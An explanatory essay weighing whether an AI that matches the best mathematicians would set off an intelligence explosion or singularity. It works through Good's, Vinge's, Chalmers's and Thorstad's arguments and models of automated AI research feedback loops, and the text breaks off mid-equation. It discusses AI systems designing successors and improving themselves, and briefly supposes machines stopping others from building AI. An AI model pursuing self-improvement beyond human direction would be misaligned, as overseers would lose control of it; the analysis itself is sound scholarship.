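# Whether a human-level creative AI mathematician implies an intelligence explosion or singularity

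## The question and the terms it depends on

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The singularity is the point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast for people to understand or predict. For most of the sixty years since the statistician I. J. Good described the explosion, mainly philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed these ideas, because no machine did original research at the level of the best people. Then in 2026 AI systems settled a string of famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Those results made it a concrete question whether an intelligence explosion follows once a machine can do creative mathematics as well as the best mathematicians.

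People drew opposite conclusions from the Riemann proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 and had worked it out with the company's model Claude. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replied that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that no car could yet drive itself anywhere without human help, though most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

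Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the inference explicit. In a post covered by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he called AI research "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann hypothesis. He went on to predict that the models would be able to automate "all of AI research" (Hindustan Times, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman had already rejected this kind of reasoning in October, after an earlier batch of AI proofs. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he grants that the proofs are impressive but denies that they show an ability to invent theories or to sustain self-improvement without people.

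Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from words like "human-level", "superhuman" and "singularity", each of which has several meanings.

### What mathematicians do

Mathematical research has at least four parts, and a machine could be very good at one of them and poor at another.

The most familiar is finding proofs. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* illustrates this with sums of even numbers. Anyone can add a few pairs and notice that each sum is even, but a proof explains why this is true of every pair. A machine is at human level here if it settles open statements of the kind that leading specialists settle, about as often as they do.

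Finding counterexamples is a different job. It requires constructing a single object that breaks a general claim, which is enough to disprove the claim. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry that had been open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, so a counterexample can also provide a reusable method. Human level here means constructing things that specialists have looked for and failed to find, or had assumed did not exist.

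A computer can check proofs and counterexamples. If a proof is written in the programming language Lean, a computer can verify every step. This lets developers train a model on verified reward, a training signal that the model receives only when an automatic check, such as a proof checker, accepts its answer.

No such check exists for choosing problems. Klainerman gives the example of AI's solution of a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution exhibits flows that break down, and Klainerman thinks them highly unphysical and most probably unstable. Before computers could help, he would have considered it "professional malpractice" to have someone construct one by hand. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth for all time outside some exceptional set of starting conditions. But even top mathematicians differ in their taste in problems,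 and the Navier–Stokes problem carries a million-dollar prize, so many good mathematicians thought it worth solving. A machine chooses problems at human level if other mathematicians find a use for the answers, which can take years to learn.

The last part is building theories, which means inventing concepts that later mathematicians use. Klainerman contrasts Niels Henrik Abel's work on polynomial equations with Évariste Galois's. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves polynomial equations of degree five or higher. Galois then explained which equations such formulas can solve, by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have more or less forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. To match people at building theories, a machine would have to produce concepts that others adopt because the concepts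 make old problems easier.

A human-level creative mathematician is a system that matches the best human mathematicians at all four, which is a much higher bar than "human-level" might suggest. Earlier in 2026 the mathematician Abhishek Saha judged the leading models to be at least as good, in his own area, as "a solid and indefatigable PhD student", The Decoder reports. That is also a human level, but a lower one. A system could also far surpass the student at proofs without getting any better at choosing problems, and much of the disagreement is about this difference. The Fields medalist Terence Tao told an audience at Caltech in October 2026 that solving problems is only a means to the broader ends of mathematics, according to The Indian Express. Klainerman would still call mathematics a human enterprise even if machines took over theorem-proving entirely.

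### Speed, number and quality

"Superhuman" is ambiguous too. A machine can exceed people by thinking the same thoughts faster, by working as many copies at once, or by having ideas that no person would have.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished between the speed of a mind and its quality. He used "weak superhumanity" to describe a mind like ours that runs faster. At a million times human speed, such a mind would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a difference in quality, which Vinge admitted was hard to describe. To illustrate the distinction, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

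On number, OpenAI reportedly had as many as 10,000 AI agents working in tandem on the Navier–Stokes work, according to Klainerman. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, step by step. Copies of a machine might also cooperate better than people do. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that machines could communicate closely enough to act as a single machine, whereas human committees are limited to speech.

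A machine whose ideas are no better than those of the best mathematicians can still be superhuman in speed and number as soon as it exists, provided its owners have enough compute, meaning the hardware and running time used to train, test and run AI systems. Speed and number do not necessarily make it superhuman in quality. Ten thousand competent mathematicians might together find what one great mathematician would have found, or, like Vinge's dog, they might never find it however long they worked.

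### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

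Most of the force of Good's argument comes from how he defines the machine. A machine far better than everyone at everything is necessarily better at designing machines. A human-level creative AI mathematician falls short of that definition in two ways. It matches the best people rather than surpassing them, and it does so only in mathematics.

Good briefly considered the gap between equalling human intelligence and surpassing it. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without giving a supporting calculation, that if anyone could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent.

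His earlier versions had set the threshold lower. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. The 1962 essay started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton". People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected progress at that stage to be "explosive", meaning far faster than any science had ever moved. This version is the closest to the case of a machine mathematician because it starts with an exceptional but human kind of mind, though the baby Newton could learn anything, including engineering. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted people, but he thought this unlikely.

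Vinge's idea came from a different worry, about whether anyone could predict the future. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage in its entry for *Singularity*. He thought the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, because they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Ten years later, Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways it could happen: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

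In Good's explosion, machines design better machines and progress speeds up. Vinge's singularity is the point at which something smarter than people controls events and people can no longer foresee what will happen. Either could happen without the other. If AI research made five years of progress in six months and then stalled, while human scientists followed every step, that would be an explosion but not a singularity. A singularity without an explosion could occur if biologists raised a few people so intelligent that nobody else could anticipate what they would do. Our existing models of the future would then fail, even though no machine had designed another. Vinge tended to treat the two ideas as one, and his 1993 essay called both superhuman intelligence and the intellectual runaway "the essence" of the singularity.

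Economists and mathematicians use "singularity" in a third, stricter sense, to mean growth without limit in finite time. A quantity x grows this way if, for example, it grows at a rate proportional to its square, dx/dt = kx². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and x would become infinite after two years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit outside the equation must stop this growth first. Ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, doesn't produce a singularity, because x doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date.

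The distinction matters when people say the singularity has arrived because progress looks so steep. The neuroscientist Anil Seth observes in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind. No moment on such a curve is special, so steepness alone can't show that we have reached a singularity.

Public argument mostly blends these senses. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity", Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, replied with a definition that combines Good's runaway with Vinge's unpredictability. They objected that a model cannot alter its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while it is running. That is true of the systems they describe, but in Good's argument a machine designs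 its successor and need not rewrite itself. Their other objection, that people still start and organise each round of improvement, is more relevant to Good's argument. Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more. It comes in degrees, and a process can be recursive while people still do part of the work.

### From mathematics to an explosion in five premises

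Wang went from the Riemann hypothesis to self-improving machines in a couple of sentences, but the inference from a human-level creative AI mathematician to an intelligence explosion requires five premises when written out in full.

1. Extension: the method that reached human level in mathematics goes on well past it. A method of building AI is extendible if its developers can push it further, with more compute, say, or more training, and get more capable systems. (Bowden's usual method of making human brains is not extendible in this sense. Having more children does not produce cleverer ones.) The premise is stronger or weaker depending on whether "past" refers to speed, number or quality.

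2. Transfer: skill at mathematics carries over to AI research, or else mathematical results make AI better. In the study of AI, transfer is improvement in one kind of task that comes from training on another. LeCun's remark about cars is a doubt about transfer, and Wang's ranking of AI research below the Riemann hypothesis is an attempt to supply it. The route through results is separate. A machine that knew nothing of AI research might find a quicker way to multiply large tables of numbers, an operation that takes up much of a model's compute, and engineers could put it to use.

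3. Returns: automated research yields enough improvement to speed up the next round. The usual measure is a number r, which counts how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, then doubling all the research done so far makes the software four times as efficient, so that the same compute does four times as much.

4. No bottleneck: no slow step holds the process back. A bottleneck is a step that stays slow and so limits the speed of the whole. If experiments take up half the time of a project, and machines make everything else instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. Wang's own list of what still separates the models from surpassing people in every field, as Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes it, was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". An editor had raised a similar point as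 early as 1962, in a note at the end of Good's essay: some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

5. Duration: the acceleration lasts long enough to matter. Each round might speed up the next for a while and then run into a limit, such as the ceiling that Good considered. Whether the result deserves the name of an explosion depends on how much progress comes before that.

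Someone can accept that a machine has become the best mathematician in the world and still reject any of these. All five together lead only to Good's explosion. Vinge's singularity also requires that people lose the ability to understand and predict what is going on. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 human researchers were still setting the agenda, supplying the initial strategies and interpreting the machines' results. An intelligence explosion could begin while researchers were still doing all of this.

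## Philosophical arguments for and against the step beyond human level

People are already human-level mathematicians, and their ability has not exploded. For centuries the best of them have worked on hard problems, trained students and published their results, yet a gifted mathematician today has much the same kind of brain as Abel or Galois had. Suppose a university replaces one of its mathematicians with a machine that is exactly as good. The machine has the same taste in problems and finds the same proofs the person would have found, at the same pace and for the same salary. The consequences would be the same as if the university had kept the person. So if a machine mathematician sets off an explosion, it must be because it differs from a human one in some way.

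This substitution argument is correct, but it shows only that equality alone implies nothing further. It doesn't show that a real machine would equal a person in every respect, and it is hard to imagine one that would. It also treats the human record as finished. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010) that people are the clearest case of a system able to amplify intelligence, since they may be able to build machines more intelligent than themselves. If so, humanity is still on the slow first step of an explosion, and the lack of rapid growth in intelligence so far is little evidence about the next step.

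Teaching is the nearest human equivalent of machines designing machines, and it has not led to an explosion in teaching ability. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers parodies Good's argument, starting from a remark by a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A superteacher is defined as someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests several ways this argument might fail. Perhaps no extension of ordinary training produces a superteacher. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The brain also limits what any teacher can achieve. Anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion must hold that designing machines differs from teaching people in these respects.

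### What a machine has that a person lacks

A machine mathematician would probably differ from a human one in speed, cost, how many copies of it can exist, and how easily engineers can alter it.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that if a simulated society and everything around it sped up together, its inhabitants would notice no change, except perhaps that the outside world had slowed down. If a thinker sped up but its surroundings did not, it would have longer to reflect on each observation but would get fewer observations per hour of thought, so its decisions would be better reasoned but less well informed.

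Faster thinking would help mathematicians more than almost anyone else, because they need so little from the outside world. At ten times human speed, a machine gets through in one year a train of thought that would take a person ten. Ten people couldn't match this by working together, because they can't divide a single train of thought between them. A machine doing AI research at the same speed would spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

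Hutter argues that using extra compute to add individuals, such as copies, leaves each one as limited as before, though the society as a whole may produce more inventions per year. He allows that a large enough society might count as a single, more intelligent organism, as ant colonies and beehives seem cleverer than their members. But he doubts that adding individuals raises intelligence indefinitely, and he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent it is.

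A numerical example shows the difference between having more mathematicians and having better ones. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a human-level mathematician at ten times human speed, so that in a year they do the work of 100,000 people. Suppose also that one person working for a year would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular idea. A lone mathematician would need a million years on average to find it. The copies' chance of finding it in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10%, and they have even odds of finding it within seven years. If the idea is beyond the ability of every copy, the chance is zero however many copies the company runs.

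The example overstates what the copies can do by treating them as independent. Copies of one model share its habits and blind spots, so 10,000 of them may achieve far less than 10,000 different people. The example also understates what they can do by treating each mathematician's chances as fixed, although mathematicians build on one another's results. An idea that nobody can reach this year may be reachable in five years, once somebody has proved the intermediate steps. The zero applies only to ideas that no human-level mind would reach even after reading everything the others had written. Nobody knows how many such ideas exist, if any.

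The cost of an AI mathematician matters mostly because it determines how many a budget can buy. Bowden's remark that there are easier ways to make a human brain is right as long as the machine costs more than a human mathematician. If it costs a hundredth as much, the same budget buys a hundred of them. Low cost also makes it worthwhile to do work that nobody would have asked a person to do, such as the Navier–Stokes construction that Klainerman would once have discouraged.

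The last of the four differences is that engineers can edit a software mind. Hutter expects that copying and modifying such minds will be easy, which would also make them easy to experiment on. Engineers can change how they train a model, test the old and new versions on the same thousand problems, and keep the better one. They can't do this with a human mathematician. Of the four differences, editing is the most likely to raise the quality of the machine's ideas, but someone has to know which edits to try, and being good at mathematics doesn't guarantee that.

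### From human level to superintelligence

The best-known attempt to turn Good's reasoning into a careful argument is Chalmers's paper of 2010. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

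1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040.

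Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not obviously extendible, and neither is emulating a brain, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Past a certain point, a better simulation of the same brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks machine learning probably is extendible, since developers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. He adds that if people first reached human level by a method that wasn't extendible, the resulting machines would help them look for one that was.

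The third premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Whether the premise holds depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

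Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume general intelligence exists, and this version suits a machine mathematician better. It requires a capacity G that is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G can build systems with still more G, in at least the same proportion. It also requires a capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some particular kind of reasoning.

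Mathematical ability is G only if better mathematicians are proportionately better at building mathematicians. If it is merely H, it will improve enormously once some other ability explodes, but a machine that has only mathematical ability can't start the process. Among people, the connection between being a good mathematician and producing good mathematicians is weak. Great mathematicians have sometimes founded great schools, but nobody thinks that a mathematician twice as good has students who are twice as good. The connection may be stronger for machines, because AI research uses a good deal of mathematics. Even so, the argument needs a premise that mathematical ability transfers to building AI, and this premise is easy to miss because the original version is stated in terms of "intelligence".

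Chalmers sorts the obstacles into three groups: structural obstacles, correlation obstacles and defeaters. Structural obstacles include a ceiling on intelligence and diminishing returns. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that explodes does not increase any other ability of interest. Defeaters may be situational, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motivational, when people or machines decide not to build successors or stop others from doing so. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacles. But when he asked cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would let the research continue, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Klainerman reports that in 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development of the most advanced models. Such a slowdown would be a mild motivational defeater.

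Chalmers counted about seven of the paper's twenty-six commentaries as wholeheartedly sceptical. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made two of the more exact objections, that a series of ever-smaller improvements reaches a limit and that no method can be extended for ever. Chalmers replied that he stipulates a minimum size for each improvement, so the dispute is over whether improvements of that size will keep coming. As for extending methods, he needs a method to extend only far enough to get from AI to AI+, after which more intelligent machines would find new ones.

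He was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. His fallback was that even if human beings are close to the best possible algorithms, speed and number alone might produce something near AI++. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. Even counting only a hundred geniuses, that being would have more than fifteen billion times the output of one person, compared with 100,000 times for the copies in the example above. The real project also had to build reactors and enrichment plants, which faster thinking would not have sped up very much. The fallback works better in mathematics than in almost any other field because mathematics doesn't require building such plants.

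### Whether a method that starts from human proofs is extendible

Leading models begin by learning to predict text that people have written, including much of the mathematical literature. A system that did nothing else would have the same problem as brain emulation. If it predicted perfectly what the best mathematicians would write next, it would write like them, and further practice would not improve it. It might not even reach that level. Klainerman observes that published texts record ideas only after they have been put into words and symbols, so the machine has access to the finished proof but not to the work of imagination that led to it.

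Still, a machine that imitates everybody differs from any single person, because it has read something of every field, while a human mathematician knows only a few well. It can apply a technique from one field to another where no specialist would have thought to look, without being cleverer than either specialist. Klainerman grants that AI is good at this kind of searching and combining. Developers also go beyond imitation by training models with verified rewards, through which a model may learn to do things that no person already knew how to do.

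The method seems extendible beyond human level for proofs and counterexamples, because a checker can tell a correct answer from a wrong one even if no human could have found it. This is more doubtful for choosing problems and building theories, where the only judges are people, who may not recognise taste better than their own. A machine could therefore surpass the best mathematicians at part of their work and only match them at the rest.

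### Human level as a point on a longer scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives a different reason not to expect progress to stop at human level. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, he observes that people deal only with other people in everyday life, so they picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer line that has the mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near its left end, with the last two close together, and extends far to the right. Human level is an arbitrary point on this line, so a developer whose machines have progressed from mouse to village idiot has no reason to expect them to stop at Einstein.

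AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* separates the claim that human performance falls within a narrow band from the claim that moving a machine across that band takes little development effort. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since even a small improvement in performance can take a lot of work. Language models have spent several years inside the human range, better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. Progress through that range has been faster in mathematics. Saha compared the leading models to a good PhD student earlier in 2026, and by November one of them had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

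Human level is also less arbitrary for a machine that learns from people than for one that evolved on its own. If most of the training material comes from people, their level is a natural place for progress to slow down, even though no law of nature prevents further progress. Yudkowsky's picture is good evidence against a barrier, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to go beyond human level.

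Intelligence may also have an upper limit. Hutter begins with noughts and crosses, where nobody can play more intelligently than a player who never makes a mistake. He and a colleague have proposed a general measure of intelligence that also has a maximum, so intelligence can't explode on this measure. It scores an agent between zero and one by its expected performance across all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, which no real computer can reach.

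Hutter doesn't conclude much from this, because the scale is partly a matter of choice. As a score I approaches one, 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, though nothing about the agent has changed. A tiny lead near the top could also decide who wins, as a split second does in a race. He doubts that people are already close to the maximum but can't rule it out. The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, is more doubtful about the room left above human level. He treats intelligence as closeness to an ideal, and it isn't clear to him that there is enough room for more than a few generations of steady percentage gains.

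Mathematics has no ceiling like that of noughts and crosses, where a player can learn to play perfectly. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable, so there will always be harder theorems to find. Whether minds could be much better than ours at finding them is a separate question. But it would be a strange coincidence if humans were the best possible algebraic geometers, since evolution never selected anyone for algebraic geometry.

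### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may reach human level but doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs a great deal of evidence and that its defenders have offered very little.

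Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry kept spending more as the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the ideas that are left to find, so better researchers don't help.

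He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow growth, and gives world population as an example of growth that did slow. A 1960 model, fitted to the accelerating population growth of the time, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. About eight billion people are alive in 2026, and the United Nations has projected that the total will level off at around eleven billion.

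Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their ability to design things was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas had not yet been used up. He also argues that the comparison confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and didn't invent the computer.

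Thorstad is equally critical of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the argument into an equation. The rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard it is to improve. Suppose effort is proportional to intelligence, I, because the machines do the work. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom supposes that it falls as 1/I. The rate of growth is then proportional to I², which gives a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. In his version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on the history of computer chips, but Thorstad points out that chips got harder to improve over that history.

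One of his arguments is weaker than the others. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in measures such as chess ratings and the accuracy of weather forecasts, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points about a hundred to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that changing the scale can make almost any claim about explosive growth true or false, and this applies to sceptics' claims too.

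Thorstad's case is strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude. He concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know. An intelligence explosion that compresses five years of progress into six months and then fades is close to that kind of jump, and it would still be the most important event in the history of the technology. His fishing argument also leaves out the number of people fishing. If machines multiply the number of researchers faster than ideas get harder to find, progress still speeds up. The measure of returns to research effort, r, is meant to capture which of the two is faster.

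### A theorem about machines that design machines

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, the mathematician Samuel Alexander (2019) tries to show mathematically that a designer can't produce anything more intelligent than itself. His agents only know things. Each agent is a set of true statements that a computer could list if it ran forever, and it knows whatever follows logically from what it knows.

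Alexander measures these agents with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and much later ω × 2 and ω². Computer programs can stand for ordinals, starting with a program that prints nothing, which stands for 0. A program that prints only programs for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs, so one that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever stands for ω. To get further, one has to notice the pattern so far and write a program that covers all of it. Alexander conjectures that each of these steps takes more intelligence than the last. He defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the agent knows a program and knows that the program stands for an ordinal.

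His theorem is that if agent A knows the code of agent B, and knows that everything B knows is true, then A is more intelligent than B. The proof is short:

1. A uses B's code to write a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal.
2. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything on this list is genuine.
3. So A knows that its own new program is genuine too, and that program stands for an ordinal greater than any B can name.

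Alexander argues that a machine that designs another machine presumably knows the new machine's code and presumably makes sure that it believes no false mathematics. By his measure, the designer must then be more intelligent than the machine it designs. He also proves that a chain of such designers, each knowing the code and truthfulness of the next, can't go on forever, because a descending sequence of ordinals always ends. This is a weak limit, since a finite chain can still be as long as anyone likes.

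The theorem is correct, but its assumptions fit real AI badly. A company that trains a neural network has the code, in the form of billions of numbers, and can test the network, but doesn't know that the network believes only truths. Alexander himself points out another way around the theorem, in which two machines each write half of a third and keep their halves secret, so that neither knows the whole code. He claims only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion".

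The bigger problem is that the measure ignores time. Suppose a machine asserts only statements whose proofs Lean has checked. A designer who trusts Lean and knows the machine's code satisfies the conditions of the theorem, and so counts as more intelligent than the machine. But the machine might prove in a week what its designer would not have proved in a thousand years. The designer might catch up given unlimited time, which the agents in the theorem have.

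### Inventing a framework

Klainerman questions what optimisation can do, but he accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and tests each change, and some changes make it better at finding more. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the model it runs on. In each case people chose the objective and decided what would count as better.

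Klainerman argues that the great advances in science came from changing the framework, and he asks what the "loss function", the measure of error that a model learns to reduce during training, would be for discovering calculus or evolution. Nobody could have got from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's theory of gravity by reducing the error a little at each step, because Einstein's theory describes space and time in terms that Newton's doesn't have. Until someone explains how an optimiser could make such leaps, and keep making them ever faster, Klainerman expects the ideas behind major improvements in AI to come from people.

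He compares building a self-improving AI to making a living cell out of ordinary chemicals. Biologists have made many of the components, but reactions that work separately can interfere with each other when combined, and nobody has assembled a system that sustains itself. He thinks self-improving AI is in the same position, because improving components under human direction is very different from achieving a process that keeps itself going.

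The analogy with the cell raises a fair concern about autonomy, but an intelligence explosion doesn't strictly need autonomy. The argument about frameworks is harder to defend, because Einstein developed general relativity without being given a loss function for it. Evolution shaped his brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, and the ability to invent new physics was a by-product. Chalmers makes a similar point, that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence without any foresight. Training a model on a narrow objective might likewise produce abilities outside that objective, but there is no guarantee that it will, and evolution took a very long time.

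A human-level creative AI mathematician would, by definition, build theories as well as the best people do. If Klainerman is right about optimisation, present methods will never produce such a machine. That would be a reason to doubt the premise that one will exist, but it would leave open what happens if somebody builds one by another route. His argument is an objection to predictions like that of Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and predicted that summer that AI would be superhuman within a few years at definitions and conjectures as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible.

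Concepts can be measured to some extent, because a good one shortens many old proofs and a computer can count the lines. Klainerman and others' proof of the stability of black holes is well over two thousand pages long, and Klainerman can think of no more important goal than a shorter and more conceptual version. If a machine cut it to two hundred pages, it would have optimised a definite quantity, but someone would still have to read the result to see whether it contained a new idea or only a tidier calculation.

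## Economic models of automated AI research

Thorstad's objection does not settle whether machines would add researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. Economists compare these two rates with a standard model of innovation, which several groups have applied to AI research.

### The feedback loop

These models usually start from a world in which machines can do all of AI research and the supply of chips is fixed. The loop then has three steps:

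1. A company runs its AI model as a workforce of automated researchers. The size of the workforce depends on how many chips the company has and how much computing each copy needs.
2. The automated researchers improve the software, which includes the algorithms, the training data and the code.
3. Better software does the same work with less computing. The same chips can now run more researchers, or better ones, and the company sets them to work on the next improvement.

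The automated workforce would be large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate its size from tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models.

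If efficiency grows as cumulative research effort to the power r, what happens next depends on r. To double efficiency, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. This factor measures the growing difficulty that Thorstad's pond illustrates. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, which then does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

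| r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | about 53 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | about 4.4 years |

If r is below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress keeps slowing but never stops. If r is exactly 1, the two cancel out and efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

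When r is 1.5, the doubling times in years are 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on, which add up to about 4.8. In the model, efficiency passes every finite level within that time, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. No real process can do this, because the fortieth doubling would have to take about an hour, including the time to test and install the new software, and later ones would have to take seconds. Physical laws also limit what a chip can compute, so r must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on how many doublings happen before then. Ten would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

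Chan and colleagues use a more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe whole economies:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

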